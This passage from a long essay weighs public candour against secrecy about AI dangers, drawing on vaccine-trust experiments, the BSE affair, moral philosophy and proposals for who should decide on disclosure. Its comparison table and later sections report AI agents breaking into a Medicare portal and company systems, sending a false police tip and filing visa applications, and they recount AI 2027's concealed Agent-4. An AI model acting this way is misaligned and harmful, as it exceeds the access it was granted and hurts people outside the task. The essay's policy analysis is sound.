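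Most of this research concerns sudden, local disasters. People in a burning building can see the danger, know roughly what to do, and don't face it for long. A dangerous AI system might be invisible and remain a threat for years, and ordinary people might have no useful way to respond. The bombing of cities in the Second World War is a closer comparison because it went on for so long. American investigators found little chaos in the German and Japanese cities, even after the atomic bombs, which were unfamiliar. In Hiroshima, resignation and depression were more common than panic, according to Clarke's note on John Hersey's book about the city. Officials who announce a lasting AI threat might have more reason to worry about people giving up than about panic.

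Clarke also accepts that societies overreact to some threats, citing scares about witches, drugs and sex. A hidden enemy who looks like one's neighbours is more like a witch than a fire, so Roslin's worry was reasonable.

The research also does not rule out every harmful reaction to news. In a bank run, each depositor may be acting sensibly by withdrawing her savings. An official who fears a run should say so, because a run is a different problem from panic and has different remedies, such as guaranteeing deposits.

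### Admitting drawbacks and doubts

The second belief, that reassurance preserves trust, is easier to test by experiment. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues compared vague statements about vaccines with plain ones that disclosed either good or bad features. More than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

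Disclosing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

A health official who cares only about this month's vaccinations might still prefer to hide a drawback, since disclosing it can put people off. But some of those people may be making a reasonable decision, if the drawback matters to them, and the official will probably need the public to believe her again.

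Candour also has to be easy to understand. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical about vaccines in general. Of those who became more sceptical, about 61% felt important information was missing, but about 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand. People aren't always good judges of why they changed their minds, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

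*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports an April 2021 experiment that compared messages urging people in Britain to get vaccinated with versions rewritten to set out the benefits, risks and uncertainties instead. According to the Harvard School of Public Health's summary, participants found the balanced messages no less trustworthy than the persuasive ones, and those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found them slightly more trustworthy.

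*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people in total, on what happens when officials admit they don't know the answer. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a single figure. Others also saw a numerical range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people, or a sentence saying that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

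In that experiment, the vague sentence lowered readers' trust in the figure by about one point on a seven-point scale, while the range made no statistically significant difference. The researchers then combined all four experiments. The table shows the changes compared with giving a single figure, in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

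| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Trust in the number fell slightly when it was given as a range, and trust in the people who produced it barely changed. The fourth experiment used figures on migration, which divides the British public. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall, but they reacted to the uncertainty as everyone else did.

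The team also tested this on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a real article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, an "estimated" 3.9%, or an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered questions, the range made the figure seem less certain but didn't measurably change trust in the figure or in the statisticians. These readers already trusted the statisticians, rating them 5.28 out of seven on average, so the result might not hold for a source people distrust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment with 10,519 people that used Covid figures. It found that a range might slightly reduce trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

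### When the reassurance turns out to be wrong

The experiments described so far measure people's opinions soon after they read a statement. But officials who reassure the public risk being contradicted by information that comes out later. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tests that risk more directly.

In November 2020, researchers asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a Covid vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate and that there might be things the government didn't know yet. The two groups trusted the representative equally. Both then read that the best research put the figure nearer to 40%.

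Both groups lost trust, but the group that had heard the confident announcement lost more, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had heard the uncertain announcement would be more trusting about 60% of the time.

The uncertain announcement was wrong too, since 40% is outside the range it gave, but admitting doubt seems to have protected the speaker anyway. However, the confident announcement promised that the government would be able to lift its restrictions, while the uncertain one said only that it might, so some of the lost trust may have come from the broken promise. The participants were also young on average, mostly women, and not very trusting of the government to begin with.

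A larger survey experiment in December 2020 supports the same conclusion. Stedtnitz and colleagues gave 2,165 people figures for a hypothetical vaccine, some with a range and some without. At first, seeing the range reduced confidence in the vaccine only a little. When the vaccine then did worse than expected but stayed within the range, people who had seen the range kept more of their confidence than those who had not.

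Stressing uncertainty can also reduce trust. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an example. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped saying clearly that there was no link between vaccines and autism, and began emphasising that a link couldn't be ruled out. In a study of nearly 3,000 Americans, researchers showed some people the old version and others the new one. Those who read the new version thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the health authority less.

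The new text expressed more doubt than the evidence justified. It was also vague, since "can't be ruled out" could describe a chance of one in three or one in a billion, and similarly vague sentences reduced trust most in the experiments by van der Bles and her colleagues. The Copenhagen researchers say they don't oppose openness about uncertainty, but think it should be in proportion to the evidence.

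### Why secret information can seem better

Secrecy doesn't always reduce trust. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) found that people use secrecy as a rule of thumb for judging quality, at least in American foreign policy. In the first experiment, people recommending which foreign politicians to support gave more weight to secret information than to public information.

In another experiment, participants read two real government papers from 1995 about stopping a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The government had since released both under the Freedom of Information Act, so the researchers could present the same text as either secret or public. Participants thought the information was better when they believed it was secret. The researchers wrote in a *New York Times* article, "Do You Wanna Know a Secret", that people also tend to think a decision is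 wiser if it rests on secret information.

Officials can therefore gain credibility by saying they have seen classified evidence, even when the evidence is poor. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports a related effect from two survey experiments. Public support for using military force could rise when unnamed officials revealed selected foreign policy secrets, apparently because people inferred that the policy would succeed.

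People care why a government is being secretive. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* describes a survey experiment in which people generally disliked secret negotiations. They were more tolerant if the talks involved sensitive information or if secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less tolerant if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. The public usually has to take the government's word for which reason applies.

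It isn't clear how far this applies to AI companies. Withholding the details may have made Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of flaws sound more impressive, but people in the experiments could read the supposedly secret government papers. Programmers who have seen many exaggerated bug reports may be less impressed by a claim that comes without details.

### British beef

The British government reassured the public about BSE, or "mad cow disease", for years, whereas experiments last minutes. Vets identified this fatal brain disease in cattle in 1986. Scientists first expected it to behave like scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that isn't known to infect people. In 1989, as a precaution, the government banned from human food the parts of cattle most likely to carry the disease, such as the brain and spinal cord.

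Ministers and their medical advisers repeatedly told people that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. According to the inquiry report quoted in The Telegraph, the Chief Medical Officer, Donald Acheson, didn't explain that he considered beef safe only because the parts that might be infectious were being removed. His listeners would not have known that his assurance depended on slaughterhouses doing this properly.

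Meanwhile, scientists were becoming less confident that BSE would behave like scrapie. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced that ten people had a new form of the brain disease CJD and that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE. The new form of CJD went on to kill 178 people in Britain. Dorrell later told the BBC he had been wrong to say there was "no conceivable risk" from beef (*Ministers 'misled' public on BSE*, BBC, 2000).

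In October 2000, a public inquiry led by Lord Phillips criticised officials for never telling the public that they now thought BSE was more likely to infect humans (BSE Inquiry, *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry*, 2000). The inquiry did not find that the government had hidden the growing scientific knowledge about BSE. But officials kept saying that beef was safe, which gave people the impression that they couldn't catch the disease. The inquiry concluded that this impression contributed significantly to the public's feeling of betrayal in March 1996.

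The facts were available to anyone who followed the science, but the official reassurance still misled people. Similarly, an AI developer could publish a long technical report on a model's dangers while its executives tell interviewers that the model is safe.

British officials played down mad cow disease for the usual reasons, to prevent consumer panic and protect beef exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*. The same article reports that the inquiry cleared ministers of deliberately lying and called the policy one of "sedation". One witness described the reassurances as "leaning into the wind", meaning an attempt to balance alarmist newspapers, according to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*.

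The same article mentions a harm that has little to do with trust. The government's precautions often looked like a response to public anxiety rather than to a change in scientific opinion, which gave the wrong impression to the people who had to enforce them. A meat inspector who believed that the ban existed only to calm shoppers had less reason to check that every spinal cord had been removed.

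The inquiry's finding on betrayal is a careful judgement, but there is no comparison case in which ministers were franker. Many people would have been furious in 1996 whatever the government had said, because they had eaten food that might kill them. Still, the pattern closely resembles the one Batteux and her colleagues found in an experiment that did have a comparison group. Phillips said that politicians should make it plain when they aren't certain. According to Just Food, the new Food Standards Agency promised in 2000 never again to withhold vital information about food risks. That promise is also a kind of reassurance, though, and people can judge it only by what the agency does.

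### Trust that people have reason to give

A poll taken in 1995 might have made the beef policy look like a success, because many people still trusted what the government told them about beef, though they had less reason to than they realised.

A person or institution deserves trust when it is honest, competent and reliable on the matter in question. People can trust it more or less than it deserves. Many people may distrust an honest agency because of something its predecessor did, while a "secret" label can make a weak paper seem reliable.

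Nearly all the experiments measure trust without measuring whether it is deserved. In the study by van der Bles and her colleagues, people trusted a number less after seeing its range, which the researchers point out was a sensible response to new information. An official who omitted the range to avoid this would keep more trust than the number deserved. The loss of trust in the CDC is harder to judge. Readers who noticed that the agency was exaggerating a doubt had good reason to trust it less, but others may have concluded that vaccines were dangerous and that the agency had been hiding the danger.

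Officials may hold the public's trust for years by reassuring people and keeping the evidence secret. To deserve that trust, they also need to give people some way to find out when officials have misled them. Anthropic does this in a small way by publishing codes for hidden flaws.

### How much of this applies to AI

Americans seem to have little trust in the government's handling of AI, perhaps with good reason. In polling reported by CBS News in September 2026, nearly two-thirds thought US government policy would probably not make sure people use AI appropriately. The question covers everything from deepfakes to job applications, so the result doesn't show whether people expect a company or an agency to admit to a dangerous incident.

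When trust is low, officials have reason to be careful with reassurance, because many people won't believe it. The balanced vaccine messages did slightly better than persuasive ones among people who were neutral or negative about the vaccine. This suggests that candour might also help with people who are wary of AI, though applying a finding about vaccines to AI is a guess.

Fear of panic is a particularly weak reason for withholding routine information about AI, because people have already heard much worse. CBS News reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said publicly that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A government that withheld a one-page summary of a model's test results for fear of panic would have to explain why the summary was more frightening than that. It might have a better case for delaying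 news that a model was attacking hospitals that night, because people could act on the news immediately, and some might do so unwisely.

The vaccine experiments apply least well to AI where information can help an attacker. A criminal could use an announcement about a hole in a hospital's network to break in, a risk that doesn't arise when officials disclose a vaccine's side effects. The experiments give officials no reason to publish technical details before the hole is repaired. They do suggest that officials should tell people a problem exists, or at least not assure them that there isn't one.

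Losing public acceptance also has different consequences for vaccines and AI. Some people might die if a frank statement put them off the vaccine, whereas customers put off by a frank account of an AI model's behaviour may be safer, though the company loses money. Lower acceptance, the main drawback of candour in the Danish and American experiments, might therefore sometimes be a benefit with AI, although not if people also gave up an AI tool that was protecting them.

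BSE is in some ways the better comparison because the danger was new, the science kept changing, and the officials who assessed it also wanted to protect an industry. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest, since they investigate and report on products they sell. When Google decided that its model's break-ins didn't warrant disclosure because they had done no harm, it made the same sort of judgement that British officials made about beef, with less evidence available to outsiders. However, shoppers in 1996 could stop eating beef that day, whereas people usually can't move their medical records off a vulnerable server.

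Disclosure about AI may also be much more frequent than in the vaccine experiments, where people heard about one vaccine and one piece of bad news. OpenAI and Anthropic may have tens of thousands of incidents to review. Readers who saw a new report every morning might stop paying attention, or conclude that the company publishing the most reports was the most dangerous. The vaccine research does not show how to avoid penalising companies for candour in this way.

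Researchers could test some of this by copying the two-stage design that Batteux and her colleagues used. One group would read a developer's statement that its agent had entered a government website and done no harm. Another would read that the developer had found no harm so far but was still checking the logs. Both would then learn that the agent had also read internal files, as happened in Australia. Two more groups should each read one of these statements with no bad news afterwards. Many incidents are minor, and a developer deciding what to say doesn't yet know whether its own is one of them.

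## What the cases share, where they differ, and who should decide

Survey experiments can measure how candour affects trust, but they can't determine who should choose between candour and secrecy. The people who have made that choice range from the commander of a fictional warship to a team of protein researchers. The first five secrets in the table are fictional and the rest are real.

| Case | What was hidden | Who decided | From whom | How long | How it ended |
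|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Battlestar Galactica* | Cylons can look human | Adama and Roslin | The fleet and its guards | About 16 days | A bombing |
| *Battlestar Galactica* | Boomer's test result | Baltar | Everyone, including Boomer | Several episodes | Boomer shot Adama |
| *Horizon Zero Dawn* | The project would save nobody then alive | Herres and Sobeck | Soldiers and civilians | Until they died | Aloy found the records centuries later |
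| *Colossus* | The machines had stopped obeying | Two governments | The public | Unclear | Colossus announced it |
| *AI 2027* | Agent-4 | OpenBrain | The public and Congress | About a month | A leak |
| GPT-2 | The larger versions | OpenAI | The public | Nine months | OpenAI released them |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The model, and details of the flaws it found | Anthropic | Everyone but chosen partners and maintainers | Since April 2026 | Continues, though details come out flaw by flaw |
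| DNA screening | A gap in the software | Microsoft researchers | The public, and at first most DNA companies | About 14 months | The researchers published |
| EternalBlue | A flaw in Windows | The NSA | Microsoft and its customers | More than five years | Thieves stole the NSA's tools |
| US testing framework | The rules | The White House | The public and uninvited companies | Since August 2026 | Continues, with a lawsuit |
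| Limits on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The reasons | The Commerce Department | Customers and the public | Since June 2026 | Continues |
| Medicare portal | A break-in by an agent | OpenAI, then Australian officials | Services Australia, then the public | 97 days | The prime minister announced it |
| Gemini's break-ins | Three breached companies | Google | The public | About seven weeks after Google knew | A newspaper asked |
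| False police tip | An AI model had sent it | Anthropic | Philadelphia police | Nine days after Anthropic knew | Anthropic told the police, who told the public |
| State incident reports | Their contents | Three state legislatures | The public | No end date | Annual totals only |
| British beef | Officials' growing doubts about its safety | Ministers and advisers | The public | Years | People fell ill |

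This comparison leaves out two incidents from 2026. OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so no one chose to hide it. For the other incident, nobody has published when Anthropic noticed that its model had been filing visa applications.

The table is also biased because it can only include secrets that came out or that somebody admitted keeping. If a developer has kept a dangerous system hidden for two years, the table won't include it.

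### Secrets with and without an end

Anthropic gives maintainers a deadline, while the Microsoft researchers waited until the industry had adopted the repair. Both arrangements led the people keeping the secret to publish. Outsiders can check a deadline more easily than adoption. Waiting for adoption may suit the danger better, since repairs can take longer than planned, but if the people keeping the secret also decide when adoption has happened, they can put off saying so.

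The White House, the Commerce Department and the state legislatures have set neither a date nor an event.

A deadline doesn't guarantee disclosure, though. By June, Anthropic had let ten flaws pass its own 90-day limit. An end date also doesn't help if it comes too late for anyone to use the information. The planners of Zero Dawn knew roughly when their secret would stop mattering, because everyone they had deceived would be dead by then.

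### Details and rules

Anthropic's exploits or the redesigned toxin sequences would save an attacker work. It's much harder to see how he would use the White House's framework, which seems to be mostly procedure. The government already separates technical details like these from procedure in its process for software flaws.

But some rules are dangerous to publish, such as the NSA's exact threshold, and some details are harmless, such as the date Google told the three companies about Gemini. Sorting information into rules and details is a quick but fallible way to guess what a reader could do with it.

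### How the secrets ended

None of the fictional secret-keepers published what they knew before events forced them to. OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic with its ledger of flaws, and the Microsoft researchers all published by choice. They had built or discovered what they held back, and publishing it brought them credit.

Outsiders exposed most of the secrets that people and institutions kept about their own failures, including Gemini's break-ins and the Medicare breach. British ministers announced the link between BSE and human disease themselves, but only after ten people had fallen ill.

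Anthropic is an exception to this pattern. It announced its own models' break-ins within days of the testing firm's warning, although OpenAI's admission nine days earlier may have made that easier. GPT-2 fits the pattern less well than it seems to, because two students had already published a replica when OpenAI released the largest version.

### What fiction gets wrong

Fiction exaggerates how much secret-keepers know. Adama works out at Ragnar that Cylons can look human, and from then on he chooses to keep quiet. OpenAI couldn't make that choice for the first 54 days after the Medicare breach because it hadn't noticed the breach. Anthropic likewise took 72 days to notice the police tip.

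The fictional secrets also belong to a few people who could settle the matter in one conversation. In Australia the news went from OpenAI's security team to a public inbox, a technical agency, a minister's office and finally the prime minister's office. Each step could add a few days' delay without anyone deciding to keep the news secret. But real institutions also have options besides silence or a press conference, including embargoes, tiers of access and published codes.

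Outsiders play almost no part in the older stories. In *Colossus*, for example, nobody files a freedom of information request. *AI 2027* comes closer to showing outside scrutiny, with a whistleblower and subpoenas, perhaps because one of its writers had worked at OpenAI.

The stakes can also mislead, because almost any lie looks justified when the secret concerns the end of the world. An argument that might excuse Sobeck can't excuse a late email about the Medicare portal, a website of aggregate figures on health spending.

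### Kant's test and Rawls's

The people who make a policy of secrecy might still be able to defend that policy openly. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the general policy behind it, is "incompatible with publicity".

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, the test applies to the maxim behind an act, so the act itself can be secret. Police can hide the date of a raid if they could openly defend a policy of surprise raids. A policy that fails the test is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong for some other reason.

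Kant assumes that something is wrong with a policy if it would collapse once people knew about it. The fake rescue plan in *Horizon Zero Dawn* fails this test, while Anthropic's policy for handling software flaws, which the company has published, passes it.

The most serious difficulty is that Kant doesn't say how generally to describe a policy. Few people would object to "We don't publicise harmless incidents", but many would be annoyed by "We alone decide whether our model's break-ins were harmless enough to keep from you", which describes much the same conduct. Almost any secret passes Kant's test if its keeper describes it vaguely enough, and even a justified secret, such as a planned raid, fails if the description has to include the date.

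A ruler's power also distorts the test's result. A despot whom nobody can resist can announce his worst policies without undermining them, so by Kant's reasoning he passes the test more easily than a weak ruler would.

The philosopher David Luban suggests asking why publicity would ruin the policy. Criminals who heard about a raid would flee, but their wish to escape is no argument against raiding them. If hospitals would object that a company had left them unable to protect their patients, that is a good objection, and the company's need to avoid it counts against the policy. Asking why fixes much of the test, but publicity alone no longer settles the question, because somebody has to judge the objections.

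John Rawls held that the principles governing a just society shouldn't depend on anyone's ignorance of them. People should be able to tell what the principles require and whether others are broadly complying. One reason he gave is that people can endorse the limits on their lives only if they understand them. Another is that they are more likely to support institutions they can see are fair.

Rawls's standard is useful here, though applying it to an agency's disclosure policy is a stretch because he had the basic structure of society in mind. Some people briefed on the American testing framework were relying on memory, which is an unreliable way to know what a rule requires. The charter for software flaws is much clearer, but the number of flaws the board considers is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the board usually follows its own criteria.

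G. A. Cohen objected that people can act justly without such precise rules. In wartime Britain everyone was supposed to "do his bit", though nobody could have said how much that was, and a good-faith effort was enough. Rawls's defenders can reply that precision matters more when the rule demands a large sacrifice for a comparatively small benefit. A developer that holds back a profitable model for a month will want some assurance that its rivals are doing the same, and good faith may not provide it.

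### Sidgwick's morality for the few

Henry Sidgwick defended nearly the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As a utilitarian, he thought the right action is the one with the best consequences. Some actions have good consequences only while they remain rare or unknown, so he argued that it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly.

Sidgwick contrasted celibacy with lying. Universal celibacy would be disastrous, but society can safely permit celibacy because most people want to marry anyway. If society openly permitted useful lies, people would lose the dislike of lying that keeps lies rare. An enlightened few might therefore tell a useful lie while publicly condemning lying. Sidgwick concluded that they should also keep quiet about the doctrine that allows this.

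This is probably the best philosophical defence of Herres and Sobeck. It is of little use to someone reporting a software flaw, who can explain openly why she is keeping the details private.

The argument assumes that the people keeping the secret are wiser than the people they keep it from. Luban objects that the wise may be few and leaders are also few, but it doesn't follow that the leaders are wise. To judge that, one would have to look at how they got their positions. Ted Faro, too, claimed to be protecting people. Because Sidgwick wants the doctrine itself hidden, nobody outside the circle could tell someone like Faro from someone like Sobeck in time to stop him.

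Kant's publicity test may not rule out Sidgwick's defense of secrecy. A utilitarian could publish the maxim that any means are acceptable if they serve the general good, without mentioning secrecy, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a maxim might pass.

### Deciding in public what to keep secret

The philosopher Sissela Bok takes a position between these two. In *Secrets* (1982), she argues that every lie needs a justification but many secrets don't, because people need some control over what others know about them. But she holds that institutions with power over others have to show why they need secrecy. In *Lying* (1978), she evaluates a lie by asking whether an honest alternative exists, what the moral reasons on each side are, and how a public of reasonable people would respond.

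Adama's silence immediately fails the test those questions set, because he could have told only the guards. The last question is weak because someone keeping a secret can easily imagine a reasonable public that agrees with her. Bok wanted actual consultation where possible, but consulting people spreads the secret and may not settle anything, as the Microsoft researchers found.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson offered a way to consult the public without revealing the secret. In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), he argued that a government may keep a policy or its details secret only if it decides in public to allow that secrecy. He and Amy Gutmann had earlier set conditions for such secrecy. Citizens must know the general policy and that officials are withholding details, and they must have a chance to judge the policy in advance and review the details afterwards.

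Thompson's argument starts from a conflict within democracy. Citizens need information to hold officials to account, but they may also want policies that would fail if everyone knew the details. If citizens can decide publicly which kinds of secrets to allow, they keep control and the policies can still work. The published charter for software flaws comes fairly close to this. The testing framework doesn't, although the executive order at least told people it would exist.

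Rahul Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) objects that giving reasons for a secret can compromise it. Sometimes even confirming that the secret exists would help an enemy. The executive, which citizens wanted to restrain, is the body that estimates how much damage giving reasons would do, so it can refuse to give them or give very general ones. Sagar's example is the American intelligence budget. For about half a century, officials refused requests for even the total, saying that it could expose their sources and methods.

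The example now weakens his case, because Congress later forced officials to disclose budget information. It shows that Thompson's public decision can take decades, but also that officials' first estimate of the damage need not be final.

Governments may reply that an emergency leaves no time for a public decision. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Dorota Mokrosinska grants that secrecy may be necessary but denies that necessity gives a government authority for it. If officials may break a rule whenever a threat is grave enough, each new threat gives them a reason to lower the threshold, until the rule restrains nobody. She quotes Britain's Information Commissioner, who warned that if ministers kept vetoing most orders to release Cabinet minutes, every important release would count as an "exceptional case".

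In her view, people may at best look back on an emergency secret and find no reason to regret it. This matters after the emergency, because people can't look back on something they never hear about, though a critic could say it makes little difference on the night of an attack, when officials will do what they think necessary anyway. The Commerce Department may have had excellent reasons for cutting off two of Anthropic's models at ninety minutes' notice, but nobody outside can endorse those reasons while they remain secret.

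### Sagar's doubts about overseers and leakers

If the public can't check a secret, legislators or judges might do it privately. Sagar (2013), in *Secrets and Leaks*, doubts that this solves the problem. The executive controls the security agencies from day to day and can limit what overseers see. Sagar adds that lawmakers and judges are poorly placed to assess the harm a disclosure would cause, so they tend to rely on the officials they are supposed to be checking.

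That leaves people inside who are willing to break the rules. Steven Aftergood's review of *Secrets and Leaks* (2014) lists the five conditions under which Sagar thinks an official may leak:

- The leak reveals an abuse of public authority.
- It rests on clear and convincing evidence.
- It doesn't threaten public safety disproportionately.
- It is as limited as possible.
- The leaker acts openly, unless the wrongdoing is gross.

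The whistleblower in *AI 2027* would struggle to meet Sagar's conditions for a justified leak. The memo about Agent-4 contains only circumstantial evidence, and a company that hides a dangerous system may not be abusing *public* authority. Sagar calls his own conclusion "bitter medicine". Readers often can't tell a reliable leak from a self-serving one, and officials can respond to a leak with one of their own.

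Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy, thinks Sagar gives up on overseers too soon. Between 1996 and 2012, a panel inside the executive branch completely overturned agencies' secrecy decisions in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned them in another 41%. People probably appealed the weakest decisions, so the figures don't describe government secrets in general. Such a panel also can't help with a deep secret, because nobody knows to appeal. Still, in about two-thirds of the cases, officials found that other officials had kept too much secret, which is evidence against the idea that insiders always protect one another.

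### When several parties can each tell

So far the argument has mostly concerned a single keeper of a secret, but often several developers or researchers know the same dangerous fact, and any of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why well-meaning people in this position will publish too often. If each acts on her own judgement, the person most optimistic about publishing determines whether the fact gets out.

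Suppose that publishing a method of attack would really do harm, scored as −1. Each party estimates the score honestly, but with a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each party then has a 15.9% chance of thinking wrongly that publication would do good. With *N* parties, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

1 − (1 − 0.159)^*N*

| Parties able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
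|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

In the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy shielded policy from public scrutiny. Nobody in this example was selfish or especially careless, and Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to tell whether publishing was a mistake.

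The curse also works in reverse when all parties must agree. If publishing a warning would do good, scored as +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one of five parties wrongly blocks it. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have such vetoes, though they often use them for national interests. An Australian official wanted "mutual agreement" before OpenAI published anything, which would have given each side a veto.

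A majority vote deals with both problems. With five parties and the same error rates, the vote goes wrong only if three or more parties are wrong together, and the chance of that is about 3%.

Voting isn't always possible, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest other remedies. The parties can share their evidence and reasoning, unless sharing the evidence is itself dangerous. Each party can also require a larger estimated benefit before publishing alone, because a party who is the only one in favor is probably mistaken. In one version of their model, four parties who can't communicate should each publish only if they estimate its value at more than +1. Alternatively, each party can imagine how the others would vote and respect the result.

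The best-known objection is the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders, and that people may remember successful rebels better than disastrous ones. They also concede that the curse may have done good on balance in the past, when people were too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, emphasizes that concession.

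The model assumes that everyone cares about the common good and errs independently, so it fits some secrets better than others. Those assumptions are plausible for ten security teams that have found the same method of attack. But a company hiding its own accident has a private reason for silence, and urging it to defer to its peers would make things worse. Developers also read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors are probably similar. This makes any one of them less likely to act alone, but it also makes a majority vote less reliable than the 3% figure implies.

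### Four possible deciders

**The developer** usually knows first, and for a few hours it may be the only one that can act. It can meet Kant's test by publishing its disclosure policy in advance. But it gets good publicity from frightening discoveries about other people's software, not from those about its own model. With several developers, any one of them may also be optimistic enough to publish a dangerous method. Developers could reasonably control technical details until a repair is ready, but they should have to tell affected parties at once, and they shouldn't have the final say on whether their own accidents deserve public attention.

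Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a similar division for assessing risk. Some thought developers should produce the basic assessment and outsiders should test it with independent information. They warned against letting one organisation both sell services to a developer and audit it. They also suggested legal protection for a developer that discloses a danger in good faith before it has a remedy, since it might otherwise stay silent.

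**An intelligence agency** may know whether a rival government has already found the same flaw or obtained a similar model. That could settle many arguments about secrecy, because keeping something secret gives no protection from attackers who already have it. But the agency may want to use the flaw itself, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. Sagar says that asking officials to calculate the harm of disclosure is like asking a suspect to provide the evidence. An agency should share what it knows about attackers with the decision-makers, but someone with no use for the flaw should cast the deciding vote.

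**A civilian regulator** doesn't normally break into computers, and it can hold every developer to one rule, so the most optimistic developer no longer decides for the rest. Sagar's doubt about overseers still applies, because a regulator may know only what companies tell it. The EU's AI Office partly avoids this problem because it can evaluate models itself. A regulator may also have a second job. British officials, for example, were responsible for protecting the beef industry. National regulators can't solve the unilateralist's curse between countries, because the most permissive government can still let its companies publish.

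An independent board could make a secret shallower, in Pozen's sense, by bringing in people with different loyalties, such as a security engineer, a judge and someone who runs a hospital. It could decide by vote, so that no single optimist or objector determined the outcome. Members could discuss a case in private, then publish their decision and the reasons for it. Some evidence supports keeping the discussion private, at least for a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research on central banks in which experts became less willing to disagree once their minutes were public.

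A board can fail too. Whoever appoints its members can choose obedient ones, and the board will be too slow for the first night of an attack. It also needs its own evidence, which the oversight committee lacks in the worse ending of *AI 2027*. The workshop participants discussed a body modelled on the UN's climate panel, but noted that its need for consensus exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. Majority voting would weaken that pressure, though governments that lost a vote might stop cooperating.

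These deciders can share the job. The developer can handle the first hours under published rules and report to the regulator. The regulator can enforce the deadlines, and anyone who wants to keep a secret past its deadline can take the case to the board, with the intelligence agency as a witness.

The board would also need a rule for when it can't agree or can't get the evidence. If secrecy continues by default, an agency can keep a secret by withholding its papers from the board. Letting secrecy lapse unless a majority renews it would make the people who want it bring the board their reasons. If secrecy lapses for a flaw that nobody has repaired, the organisations at risk should get a warning before anyone publishes anything an attacker could use.
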